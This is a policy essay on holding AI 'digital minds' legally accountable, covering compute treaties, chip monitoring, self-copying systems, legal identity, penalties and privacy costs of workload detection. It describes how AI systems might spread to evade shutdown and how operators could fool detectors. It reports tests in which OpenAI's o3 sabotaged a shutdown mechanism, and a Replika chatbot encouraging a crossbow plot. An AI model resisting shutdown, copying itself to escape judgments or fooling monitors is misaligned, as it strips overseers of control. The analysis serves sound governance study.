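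None of this would help the victim in the libel case, who has only a civil claim. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires its parties to enforce one another's civil judgments, but it excludes defamation. In the United States, the SPEECH Act of 2010 bars courts from enforcing a foreign libel judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would also have lost under American law. A digital mind that libelled somebody in England might therefore find a haven in Virginia. Congress passed the Act to protect American writers from foreign libel suits, and a treaty that closed every haven would also remove that protection.

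### Treaties that limit computing power

Other proposed treaties would restrict AI computing itself, mainly to prevent dangerous systems from being built. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) suggests a worldwide ban on developing AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computing. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

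The draft measures training in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), which are single calculations, and computing hardware in *H100-equivalents*, each as fast as one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Activity or equipment | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
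| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
| 16 H100-equivalents or fewer | Allowed without monitoring |

The hardware limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer with only unmonitored chips could hardly train a banned model.

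Countries would verify one another's compliance in several steps:

1. Within 120 days, each country registers its large clusters, with the location and serial number of every chip, and then updates the register every 90 days.
2. Other countries look for undeclared clusters using satellites, sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. If they find evidence of one, they can request an inspection, and the host country must give access within 24 hours of the coalition's approval.
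3. Monitors at chip factories track each new chip until it is in a declared facility.
4. At declared facilities, inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic indicate whether the chips are training a model or only running one.
5. Operators log what their chips do, and inspectors repeat some of the work on trusted machines to see whether the results match.

The fifth step, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes, can work with a small sample. If inspectors repeated a random 1% of logged jobs, they would have an 87% chance of catching at least one of 200 false entries (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The second step is harder. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

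They also expect the hardware limit to become outdated quickly. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, so a 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips within two years to keep the same abilities out of reach. To avoid this, the draft would ban research into more efficient training methods and have both governments interview and monitor AI researchers. This would greatly restrict scientific freedom, but without it the treaty would eventually have to cover home computers.

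Even with perfect compliance, the draft treaty would not affect the digital mind in the libel case. Two eight-chip servers, each running a complete copy of a trillion-parameter model, have exactly 16 H100 chips between them, few enough to need no monitoring. If the mind ran in a declared data centre instead, inspectors would find a customer running an existing model, which the draft permits.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a *Pause Button* that relies more on controls inside the chips. A regulator or treaty body would issue expiring chip licences of the kind described earlier, each good for a fixed number of calculations. The owner could receive the licence on a physical device, so the scheme would work for machines that never connect to the internet. They think a version based on existing chips' firmware could be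 ready within a year but would be easy to tamper with.

A compute budget designed to prevent large training runs would barely restrict a model that is already running. Running a model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so a trillion-parameter model could produce five billion tokens with 10²² FLOP. At 100 tokens a second, that much compute would last 19 months.

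Another part of the proposal, *model locking*, is more relevant to the enforcement gap. The chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only chips with a key from an oversight body could run it. A digital mind built on a locked model could not copy itself to an ordinary machine, so most havens would be useless to it. But model locking would probably need new chips, which could take one to five years to develop. It also would not affect weights that are already public or stop the original developer from misusing the model.

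### Stopping a model that already exists

Halting training is easier than halting inference because training leaves clearer physical traces. During training, thousands of chips must exchange large amounts of data for weeks, so inspectors can recognise the traffic, or prevent it by allowing only slow cables between the chips. But a chip running a model for a criminal behaves much like one running the same model for a hospital. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring inference would be much harder and more invasive, so they want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system.

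In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider what governments would need if they acted too late. An AI system that ran only in data centres would be fairly simple to shut down once the authorities had found it, for example through its IP address. If it had spread to personal computers or a botnet, finding every copy might be impossible. As last resorts, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into cutting off parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic weapons and cyber weapons that spread widely. To slow the system's spread, they suggest that cloud companies, financial services and online job markets check customers' identities or ask for proof that they are human.

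They also rated how close to usable each measure was in mid-2025. A high rating means no technical obstacle remained, and a low rating means there was no working prototype.

| Measure | Readiness | Use against a running system |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Shows who has large machines |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Finds undeclared machines |
| Restricting the release of weights | High | Prevents new copies, but only of unreleased models |
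| Controls built into chips | Low | Could stop a chip from running a prohibited program |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Prevents copies on other machines |
| Monitoring home computers | Low | Might find copies of small models |

The measures that were ready mostly help governments find hardware. Measures that could control a model already in circulation were far from ready, so a treaty signed soon could provide for inspections and a chip register but could only commit states to research on controlling such models.

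Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running partly because, in August 2025, running them seemed unlikely to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption now looks weaker. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* describes a letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute observes that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. A compute treaty written today would probably have to include monitoring of how models are run as well, which would be much more intrusive.

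### What governments have been willing to sign

The only binding international treaty specifically on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether to ban certain uses. The rules apply fully to public authorities, but each state can choose how to address risks from private companies. National security activities are exempt. The treaty does not limit computing power, allow inspections or require a state to shut down a system at another state's request.

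The British government wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

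These aims mostly concern developers, so they would not help with a system whose developer is bankrupt or unknown. The Compact could still help if its members turned the first aim into a duty to act on one another's shutdown requests, but Burnham has not proposed that.

The United States is the largest obstacle to a treaty. In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Yet his government has been willing to control AI on its own, through its order to Anthropic and its chip rules.

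China's government has shown more interest in international institutions. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and an action plan published at the same time listed respect for national sovereignty among its principles. This suggests that China would accept a forum more readily than foreign inspectors. China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement needed no inspections and neither side had to give up anything it wanted.

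### Acting on foreign machines without consent

International law has a fairly clear rule against a government acting alone on another state's territory, even when it cannot get a treaty. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. The Budapest Convention relaxes the rule only slightly, by letting police open data stored in another party's territory if the data is public or if someone with lawful authority over it consents.

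States sometimes enforce their laws on computers in another country without its consent. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to download files from computers in Russia. An American judge accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Russia could have reacted much more strongly if the agents had deleted a program and disrupted a Russian company's computers. The French operation against the PlugX malware avoided this problem because the authorities offered other governments the deletion method and let each decide whether to use it on its own territory.

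The United States can also influence foreign machines without physical access to them. Under its remote access rule, a data centre in Malaysia may need an American licence to serve a Chinese customer, although Malaysian voters and legislators have not agreed to this. The rule depends on Malaysia's need for American chips. It avoids the delay of negotiating a treaty, but it gives Malaysia a reason to buy Chinese chips when they are good enough, which would end American influence over those machines.

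MIRI's draft would go furthest. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If there were credible evidence that any country, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage or seize its computers and, as a last resort, bomb them. A treaty cannot normally bind a state that has not agreed to it. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence, but the UN Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and many international lawyers would not accept that training an AI model is one.

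### Who would give up the most?

MIRI's draft treaty would also treat its parties unequally. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its governing council, which could amend the treaty without the other parties' agreement. The council would have to approve any inspection of a suspected site unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of itself, an option that other parties, such as Brazil or Nigeria, would not have. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it, but no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

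Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement needs both powers to work, and that neither would join if others could outvote it. They are probably right about the politics, but the arrangement resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked the rest never to acquire any. A country with no advanced chips would lose little immediately, but it would need both powers' consent to import the equipment to make its own. In exchange, it could use AI computing under supervision. That may be a fair bargain for a country that could not have built a chip industry anyway, but not for a country that was about to build one.

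Countries without chips gain more from mutual assistance. If an AI system running on a server in Virginia steals money from someone in Ghana, the victim depends entirely on American help, which is now voluntary and which a treaty would make obligatory. These countries might struggle to answer requests from others, since some havens are willing to help but lack trained police. The UN cybercrime convention provides for technical assistance, which may close such a haven more cheaply than sanctions would.

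Supporters of a treaty can point out that sovereignty has never included a right to shelter activities that harm other countries. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states. Countries also accept foreign inspectors where the danger is great enough. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

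The main argument against a treaty is that governments disagree about what counts as harm. One country may treat an AI system's publication of evidence of corruption as a crime, while another treats it as journalism. A treaty that let states act quickly against criminal uses of AI would also let them act quickly against this kind of publication. Letting a local court check that the conduct is unlawful in both countries would prevent many abuses, though it would take time. With that check, states would give up little sovereignty under a treaty for suspending named compute rentals, because each state would still carry out every order on its own territory.

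The restrictions in MIRI's draft would require states to give up far more and would do almost nothing about ordinary offences, so they need a different justification. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them. Somebody who accepts that figure and thinks the treaty would substantially reduce the risk could reasonably regard unequal votes and foreign inspectors as a small sacrifice. Those who think the risk is remote, or that the great powers would cheat, would expect states to give up a great deal for very little.

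Any of these treaties would also have to deal with states that decide to leave. A party can leave the Budapest Convention with about three months' notice, and about eight weeks later a single copy of an AI system could have multiplied to fill a haven with 250 suitable servers. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice and would make a departing country hand over or disable its large clusters first. This would stop the country from becoming a large haven, but few governments would agree to surrender their most valuable computers if they left.

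## If the machines can be reached, has the AI system been held to account?

Even a treaty that every country joined and none left would give courts power only over machines. Suppose the victim in the libel case could get a court order to switch off any server in the world. Switching one off would penalise the digital mind only if the right program was running there and losing that server made a difference to it. These doubts rarely arise with a human defendant, who has one body and cannot carry on elsewhere while it is in jail.

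### One libel and a thousand copies

If a digital mind copies itself a thousand times and one copy posts a libel, the court has to decide whom to name as the defendant. Every copy has the same weights and began with the same memories, but each runs on its own rented server.

Enforcement could target a model's weights, but if the model is public, this would also affect everyone who uses it to translate letters or check invoices. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts an English criminal case that shows the difficulty. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into royal grounds with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had described his plan to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot service Replika, and Sarai had replied that it was "very wise" and that he could do it. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Other customers' companions, which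 had not encouraged anyone to kill the Queen, presumably ran on the same model, so targeting its weights would have affected them too.

The running process that sent the post is the narrowest choice of defendant, and naming it harms no innocent copy. But that process may have stopped months before the judgment, and the system can start another with the same memories within minutes. If courts treated each process as a separate defendant, the system could escape every judgment by restarting.

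The stored memory is a better candidate. Together with the private key, it sets the digital mind apart from other users' programs, and it survives a move to another server. But anyone who controls the memory can copy it too. If the digital mind copied itself the day after the libel, two programs would remember writing the post. If it copied itself the day before, only one would remember, although the other had the same opinion of the victim and might well have written the same post.

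Naming all thousand copies would avoid the choice. This seems right if they work for a common purpose, but harsh if they do unrelated work, since a copy that had spent a year doing bookkeeping would lose its server over a post it never saw. It may also be unclear which AIs belong to the group. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, consults another company's model and brings in some cheaper agents built on a third. Three months later, the FBI calls because one of them used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say whether there was one culprit or dozens.

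Martin accepts that copies are a serious problem. In the comments on his *Legal Personhood* series, he compares them to millions of identical twins who all claim the same bank account. He concludes that a court cannot impose consequences on a digital mind unless the court can identify it as a discrete entity. A digital mind whose design makes this impossible could therefore claim little or no legal personality. He expects the solution to be technical, probably a unique identifier given to each digital mind at creation.

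A reader objected that Martin still had to say whether the identifier belongs to the weights, particular bytes on a disk, a set of servers, a session or something else. Martin tentatively answers that, for a future language model, it would belong to some combination of the weights, the persona and the text the model is working from. He also points out that a company can replace all its staff and remain the same company. However, a company's continuity comes from an official registration that nobody can duplicate, whereas every part of Martin's combination is a file that can be copied. An identifier would show which copy was registered, but not that the registered copy wrote the post.

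### Which copies does a penalty have to reach?

Arbel and colleagues make more progress by asking why a court needs the identification. *Thin* identity links an AI system's act to a human who can answer for it. That link would be enough for Krook, who finds holding AI agents themselves responsible unsatisfying in practice. He would make developers liable for harm to the public, and would make users and the people agents hire for physical tasks strictly liable for commonly known risks.

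*Thick* identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so the law can penalise them directly. Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need this, because an owner cannot foresee or supervise everything an agent does. They compare the agent to a shop employee who goes on a murderous rampage, and argue that it would be perverse if the law could hold only the shop liable.

They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain her. If both twins are happy as long as either of them prospers, Anna will confess to everything and give her savings to Betty before a court can take them. The law should treat the twins as two defendants if they care only about themselves, and as one if they share the same goals.

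The same reasoning applies to the thousand copies. Suppose that publishing the libel earns a copy $50 and that the judgment costs $100. If each copy acts only to increase its own balance and the court picks one at random, the copy that wrote the post has an expected loss of ten cents, so the libel is profitable. If the copies share a wallet and a goal, they lose $100 whichever of them the court names, so the libel leaves them $50 worse off. A court cannot inspect an AI system's goals, but it can sometimes find out which copies share money, so a shared wallet is a reasonable sign that several copies should count as one defendant.

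### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues would build this connection between money and identity into the law. Their *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, is a company that AI systems run and that identified humans own. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would work like this:

1. The owner registers the A-corp and gives its secret digital key to an AI manager.
2. The manager issues limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to read network settings or to spend up to $100.
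3. Banks and suppliers check each permission against a public register before they deal with the AI system that presents it.
4. The law treats every act under a valid permission as the A-corp's own, so the company cannot blame a rogue copy.
5. A victim sues the A-corp and collects from its assets.

Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems to form suitable groups by themselves, so nobody has to decide how many systems an A-corp contains. An AI system needs money and compute to achieve almost anything, and a manager that gave full control to a copy with different goals could lose everything. It would therefore share control only with copies it trusted. Managers would make mistakes, but the worst-run A-corps would go out of business. The survivors should behave like single agents with stable goals, and the threat of a fine should influence them. Each new copy would also have to share the same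 budget, leaving less for the others.

This is persuasive for business dealings, where the other party can insist on seeing a permission, but less so for harm to strangers. Under the proposal, an A-corp legally acts only when somebody uses its digital certificate. A manager could therefore have a copy post the libel without any permission. Arbel and colleagues recognise that strangers cannot choose who harms them, and partly for this reason they would eventually make registration compulsory for AI systems that act in public. Businesses that failed to check could share the liability. The social network would then have to demand a certificate from every AI system before letting it post, and would need a reliable way to tell AI systems from people.

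It is also unclear whose money a fine would take. An A-corp's assets belong to its human owner, who can withdraw them as dividends. The AI systems lose from a fine only if they expected to spend the money on their own goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful AI managers do this, as a kind of salary.

A-corps would also give owners limited liability by default, which invites them to divide a business among many nearly empty companies, an abuse Zucca describes. If each A-corp had to hold at least $10,000 in capital, an owner would need $10 million in capital to put each of a thousand copies in its own A-corp, but the requirement would also exclude many people who wanted to use a single agent.

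Another worry is that an AI system might behave well for years, build up resources and then use them to do something terrible. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would keep those resources where a court could confiscate them, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue. Confiscation works only if the court acts in time, and the idea that other A-corps would help is speculative. Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar they cite, concludes the opposite, that the law should ban businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime.

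The digital mind in the libel case could not have an A-corp at all, because it has no human owner.

### What does stopping a copy achieve?

Punishment can stop an offender from doing more harm (*incapacitation*), give it and others a reason not to offend (*deterrence*), or make it pay the victim (*compensation*). Martin's restraint-based consequences, which range from suspension to deletion, serve these purposes very differently.

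| Measure | Incapacitation | Deterrence | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a copy | Complete for that copy, until it restarts | Depends on whether the delay matters to it | Still possible, because the memory and private key survive |
| Restrict a copy | Only for particular acts, such as posting | Good if it loses something that its goals require | Best, because it can go on earning |
| Delete one copy | Permanent, but only for that copy | Weak if other copies share its goals | None from that copy, and the key may be lost |
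| Delete every copy | Complete, if enforcers find them all | Strong as a threat | None, unless the court takes the money first |

Deleting one copy is a light penalty if the copies share a goal, because they lose only the cost of replacing it. On the earlier figures, the weights take 67 minutes to download and an eight-chip server costs $16 an hour, so a replacement costs about $18 (67 / 60 × 16 ≈ 18), which is less than paying the victim's $100.

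If a digital mind's memory and private key are what make it a distinct defendant, enforcers could delete it by destroying every copy of those and leave the model's public weights alone. This is more feasible than recalling a published model, though memory files are small and easy to hide. Threatening deletion for a minor offence would also be counterproductive, because a system that already faces complete deletion for libel would risk no further punishment by committing fraud.

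Suspension is the safest measure when a court is unsure which copy is responsible, because the court can reverse a mistake. It would deter a system that had customers waiting, but perhaps not one whose goal had no deadline. Restriction lets the digital mind keep working and pay the victim from its income, but somebody has to control its permissions, as an A-corp's manager would. A company that only rents out the server can do little more than block certain connections.

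Incapacitation works on any program, since a machine stops when the power goes off. Deterrence works only on a system that pursues goals, learns about the penalty beforehand and expects it to interfere with those goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that capable agents already avoid what hinders their goals, whether or not they feel fear. If a tool is slow or unavailable, for example, an agent looks for another. They have published an online simulation in which language models adapt their behaviour to changing legal penalties. This is useful evidence, but a model's response to a simulated fine may not match what an agent would do with real money months into a project.

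The evidence on copies is even weaker. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that had resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that this was the only copy and that it would never run again. Some models may therefore treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves. If so, threatening to delete one copy would deter them less. But the warning may just have made the shutdown seem more important, and the tests used models from 2025. The tests also suggest a drawback of threatening deletion, since a system that would obey the law to avoid deletion has the same reason to resist the people who come to delete it.

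### Accountability without control of compute

Other proposals would act on an AI system's money, its identity or its design and leave the hardware alone.

| Route | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow or insurance | Systems that need a service whose provider demands it | Systems that can manage without the service |
| Freezing stablecoins | Holders of coins whose issuer obeys the court, even if they keep their own keys | Holders of bitcoin, and anyone who exchanges their coins in time |
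| Agent identifiers | Systems that a company runs for its users | Systems that run on their own rented servers, or that borrow an identifier |
| Registration to a legal person | Systems with an owner, and the copies they declare | Ownerless systems and undeclared copies |
| Training to obey the law | Systems whose developers trained them this way | Models that somebody has altered, and models from other developers |

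Escrow would suit the libel case if somebody required it. A social network could make each AI system deposit $1,000 with a third party before posting, enough to pay ten judgments of $100. The victim would collect from the third party without needing the private key. The court also would not have to decide which copy was responsible, because the deposit would be tied to the account. Insurance would tie up less money, but it would weaken deterrence unless the insurer raised the premium after a claim.

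The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, requires American stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order. To get such an order, the victim would have to know which coins belonged to the digital mind. The court would also have to act before hearing both sides, because a digital mind that learned of the lawsuit could exchange its stablecoins for bitcoin within minutes. To pay the victim, the issuer would also have to transfer the value of the frozen coins, for example by cancelling them and issuing new ones.

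*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with its history. The identifier could link to the instance that created it and to any instances it created. In one example, an agent starts several others to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that the police might be able to trace them through network addresses, so identifiers might only save time.

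The links would be easy to avoid, since a user could paste one instance's history into a new one by hand. A digital mind on its own rented server would also have no company to issue its identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt only checks that an applicant controls a web address, and doesn't verify the applicant's identity. A similar service for AI agents could help a court tell two agents apart, but it wouldn't identify anyone to sue.

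In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would tie every registered agent to an identified person or company. Before an agent acted, a program called a *legal interlock* would compare the proposed act with the agent's written authority, then allow it, refuse it or refer it for a decision. Each copy of an agent would have its own entry under its creator's and could never have wider authority than its creator. If a court revoked the original agent's authority, its credentials and those of all its registered copies would fail, and participating banks and businesses would refuse to deal with any of them.

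Blycha and colleagues call revocation a legal kill switch. Unlike switching off a server, it ends the agent's authority at once but may leave the program running for a time. This is a good answer to the problem of copies within the register, but they concede that AULA cannot stop anyone from copying a published model to other hardware outside it. An AI system acting on its own behalf could not register, since every entry needs an owner. Blycha and colleagues have not yet reported results from a simulation of how much harm the scheme would prevent, and they disclose that companies have applied for patents on it.

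A developer could instead try to prevent the offence. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. This would probably prevent many ordinary offences, but users can undo the training that makes an agent refuse. Arbel and colleagues point to a version of an OpenAI model from which volunteers removed most of the safeguards.

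Existing law may also be a poor guide for AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that conduct that is harmless in a human may cause damage at AI's speed and scale, and that concepts such as intent are hard to apply to machines. A digital mind would also have to decide whose law to follow, since libel law differs between countries. Even if it usually chose correctly, its obedience at other times would not help the victim when it failed. Under Martin's test, training of this kind helps a digital mind keep its duties but does not make it subject to consequences.

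### Why would an AI system choose to be punishable?

One of Martin's readers pointed out that an AI system gains trust by being punishable. That trust can be worth more than it costs. Suppose a digital mind offers to translate a manual for $1,000 in advance. A customer who sees a 10% chance that it will disappear with the money should pay no more than $900. If the digital mind first puts $1,000 of its own in escrow until the work is finished, the customer can safely pay the full price. Locking up that money for a month costs the digital mind about $4 at 5% annual interest, so making itself punishable leaves it about $96 better off.

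Agents could make similar arrangements with one another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses commitment devices, which enforce agreements between agents, but leaves open how people who deal with an agent could make it use an identifier. If most honest agents accepted such arrangements, customers would have good reason to distrust one that refused.

Arbel and colleagues expect this pressure to lead many AI systems to register, but not enough. Some agents would forge their credentials. Some customers would prefer an anonymous agent because the deal was illegal, and others would not check credentials because checking costs money and might lose them business. A voluntary scheme would therefore attract the systems least likely to need punishing.

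The digital mind in the libel case would have little reason to join, because it is not asking its victim to trust it with anything and already has a server, a wallet and a social network account. If it declines to put up a deposit, only the companies and node operators that supply these can require one as a condition of continued service.

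## What would enforcement cost in privacy, and what would make it legitimate?

A supplier can impose conditions on AI systems only if it knows which of its customers are AI systems. To find out, it has to collect information about its other customers too, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. How much information an enforcer needs depends on the measure.

| What the enforcer sees | Measures that need it | Who else it exposes |
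|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Know-your-customer checks | Everyone who rents a machine |
| Chip location | Registries and location checks | Data-centre owners, and individuals if the law covers home computers |
| Type of workload | Limits on training, checks on declared work | Companies whose plans show in the measurements |
| Content of workload | Recognising one particular AI system | Customers, and everyone whose messages or records their programs handle |

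For most businesses, giving a server provider their name is a small nuisance. It is more serious for an exiled journalist who rents a server to publish leaked documents, since a government that obtained the provider's records could identify her. The location of a chip in a data centre reveals little about anybody, but the location of a home graphics card reveals somebody's address, and a laptop's location over time reveals its owner's movements.

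The type of workload is mainly a commercial secret. A rival who learned that a company had begun a large training run could guess when its next product was due. The content of a workload can reveal far more. A server that runs a model for a counselling service holds what clients have said in confidence, so a search of one machine could expose thousands of people who never rented a computer themselves. A law that gave the police a way into sealed processors would also weaken the protection of hospital patients' records.

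The victim in the libel case needs very little of this information, because the digital mind's public posts lead to one rental, which the provider can end without reading anything. Enforcers need to watch everyone's machines only when a system has left no public trail, or when they want to find it before it does harm.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a detector far more accurate than the 95% test discussed earlier would produce many false alarms if it monitored everyone. Suppose it checks a million lawful workloads and ten unlawful ones, and flags all ten unlawful ones but only 0.1% of the lawful ones. It would then flag 1,000 lawful workloads, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

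Someone has to investigate each flagged workload, which usually means looking at its content. If inspectors looking for ten AI systems had 1,000 flagged workloads to check, and each belonged to a service with 500 users, they would search through the data of half a million people.

The same detector works much better after ordinary detective work. If investigators first used a payment record or a network address to narrow the search to 200 workloads, one of them unlawful, the detector would flag the unlawful one and, on average, 0.2 lawful ones. About five alarms in six would be correct. This is a strong argument for letting enforcers use such tools only when they have a lead.

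### Recognising a workload without reading it

Several detectors published in 2026 sort workloads by their physical effects, without reading the data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that takes nine measurements Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip. It wrongly identified 3.06% of the other work as training, which would mean about 30,600 false alarms in a million lawful workloads. A cloud company could adjust the detector to flag fewer customers, but the detector would then miss more training. The nine chips included one from a laptop and one from a desktop computer, so a government could in principle extend the method to people's homes.

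An operator who controls a chip's software could report false measurements. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume three protections that they did not build: sensor readings that the operator cannot alter, a signature on each reading, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. The last two, both forms of attestation, reduce how much the operator has to reveal, because a regulator who can trust a short signed report has less reason to inspect the machine. But a stolen chip key would defeat both, as it would defeat a location check.

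A probe outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their detector distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. But an inspector has to install the probe, and somebody has to guard it.

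Physical measurements are also less private than they seem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used them to recover a model's weights and to reconstruct what users wrote. The risk probably depends on how detailed the recordings are. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took ten million samples a second, but accuracy barely fell when they kept only one sample in 256. A law could therefore limit how finely inspectors measure and forbid them to store raw recordings, with little effect on enforcement.

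Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach, in which the operator declares all its work in advance and a detector flags anything else. Although the detector learned only from recordings of declared work on one chip, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in which the chip was secretly training a small model. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating text and 0.1% of those in which it was idle.

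Those rates are for single five-second windows. A day contains 17,280 of them, so a rate of 0.1% would produce about 17 wrong flags per chip per day. Kimpson's monitor therefore raised an alarm only when three of five successive windows looked wrong, and it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

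The scheme also shifts some of the loss of privacy to the operator's declarations, which must cover every kind of work its chips do. If an honest operator forgot to declare one, the monitor would raise an alarm almost continuously while that work ran. A dishonest operator could train a model while the inspectors made their reference recordings, and the monitor might then miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault.

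False alarms may also fall repeatedly on the same people. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published detector, one version mistook every window in which his model was lawfully reading prompts for training. A second, similar test might repeat the first one's error, so a business with an uncommon but lawful use for its chips could face one investigation after another.

None of these detectors would find the digital mind in the libel case. They detect training or undeclared work, but the digital mind's host is only running a model and could truthfully declare that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and running a model may become harder to tell apart, and finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing the computing used to run models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring whether the values in a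 chip's memory change, which it says could be feasible within three years. This comes closer to reading content but still mainly detects training. To recognise a particular digital mind, somebody has to examine its instructions, its memories or what it publishes, and only what it publishes is already public.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to make it harder for governments to restrict computing. Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025, according to *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, an article by the Mackinac Center, a think tank that supports such laws. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) declares that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use computing tools. If a restriction on lawful use infringes those rights, it must be "demonstrably necessary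 and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The test closely resembles *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding standard that American courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights.

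A Montana law that made node operators monitor all their customers' workloads would probably fail this test, because the state could catch many offenders by following leads. An identity check limited to large servers would be more likely to pass as a measure against fraud. An order to end the rental in the libel case would probably not have to pass the test, since libel is not a lawful purpose and the Act covers laws, regulations and administrative practices, not judgments in private lawsuits. The Act refers to the rights of citizens, so the digital mind could hardly rely on it, but the owner of its server might.

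The Act binds only state and local government and does not override federal law, so it has no effect on chip export rules. Montana's legislators also removed from the bill a requirement for a shutdown capability in critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The enacted text requires only a risk management policy, although the Mackinac Center describes a shutdown mechanism as part of the law, and Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under a title that mentions shutdowns.

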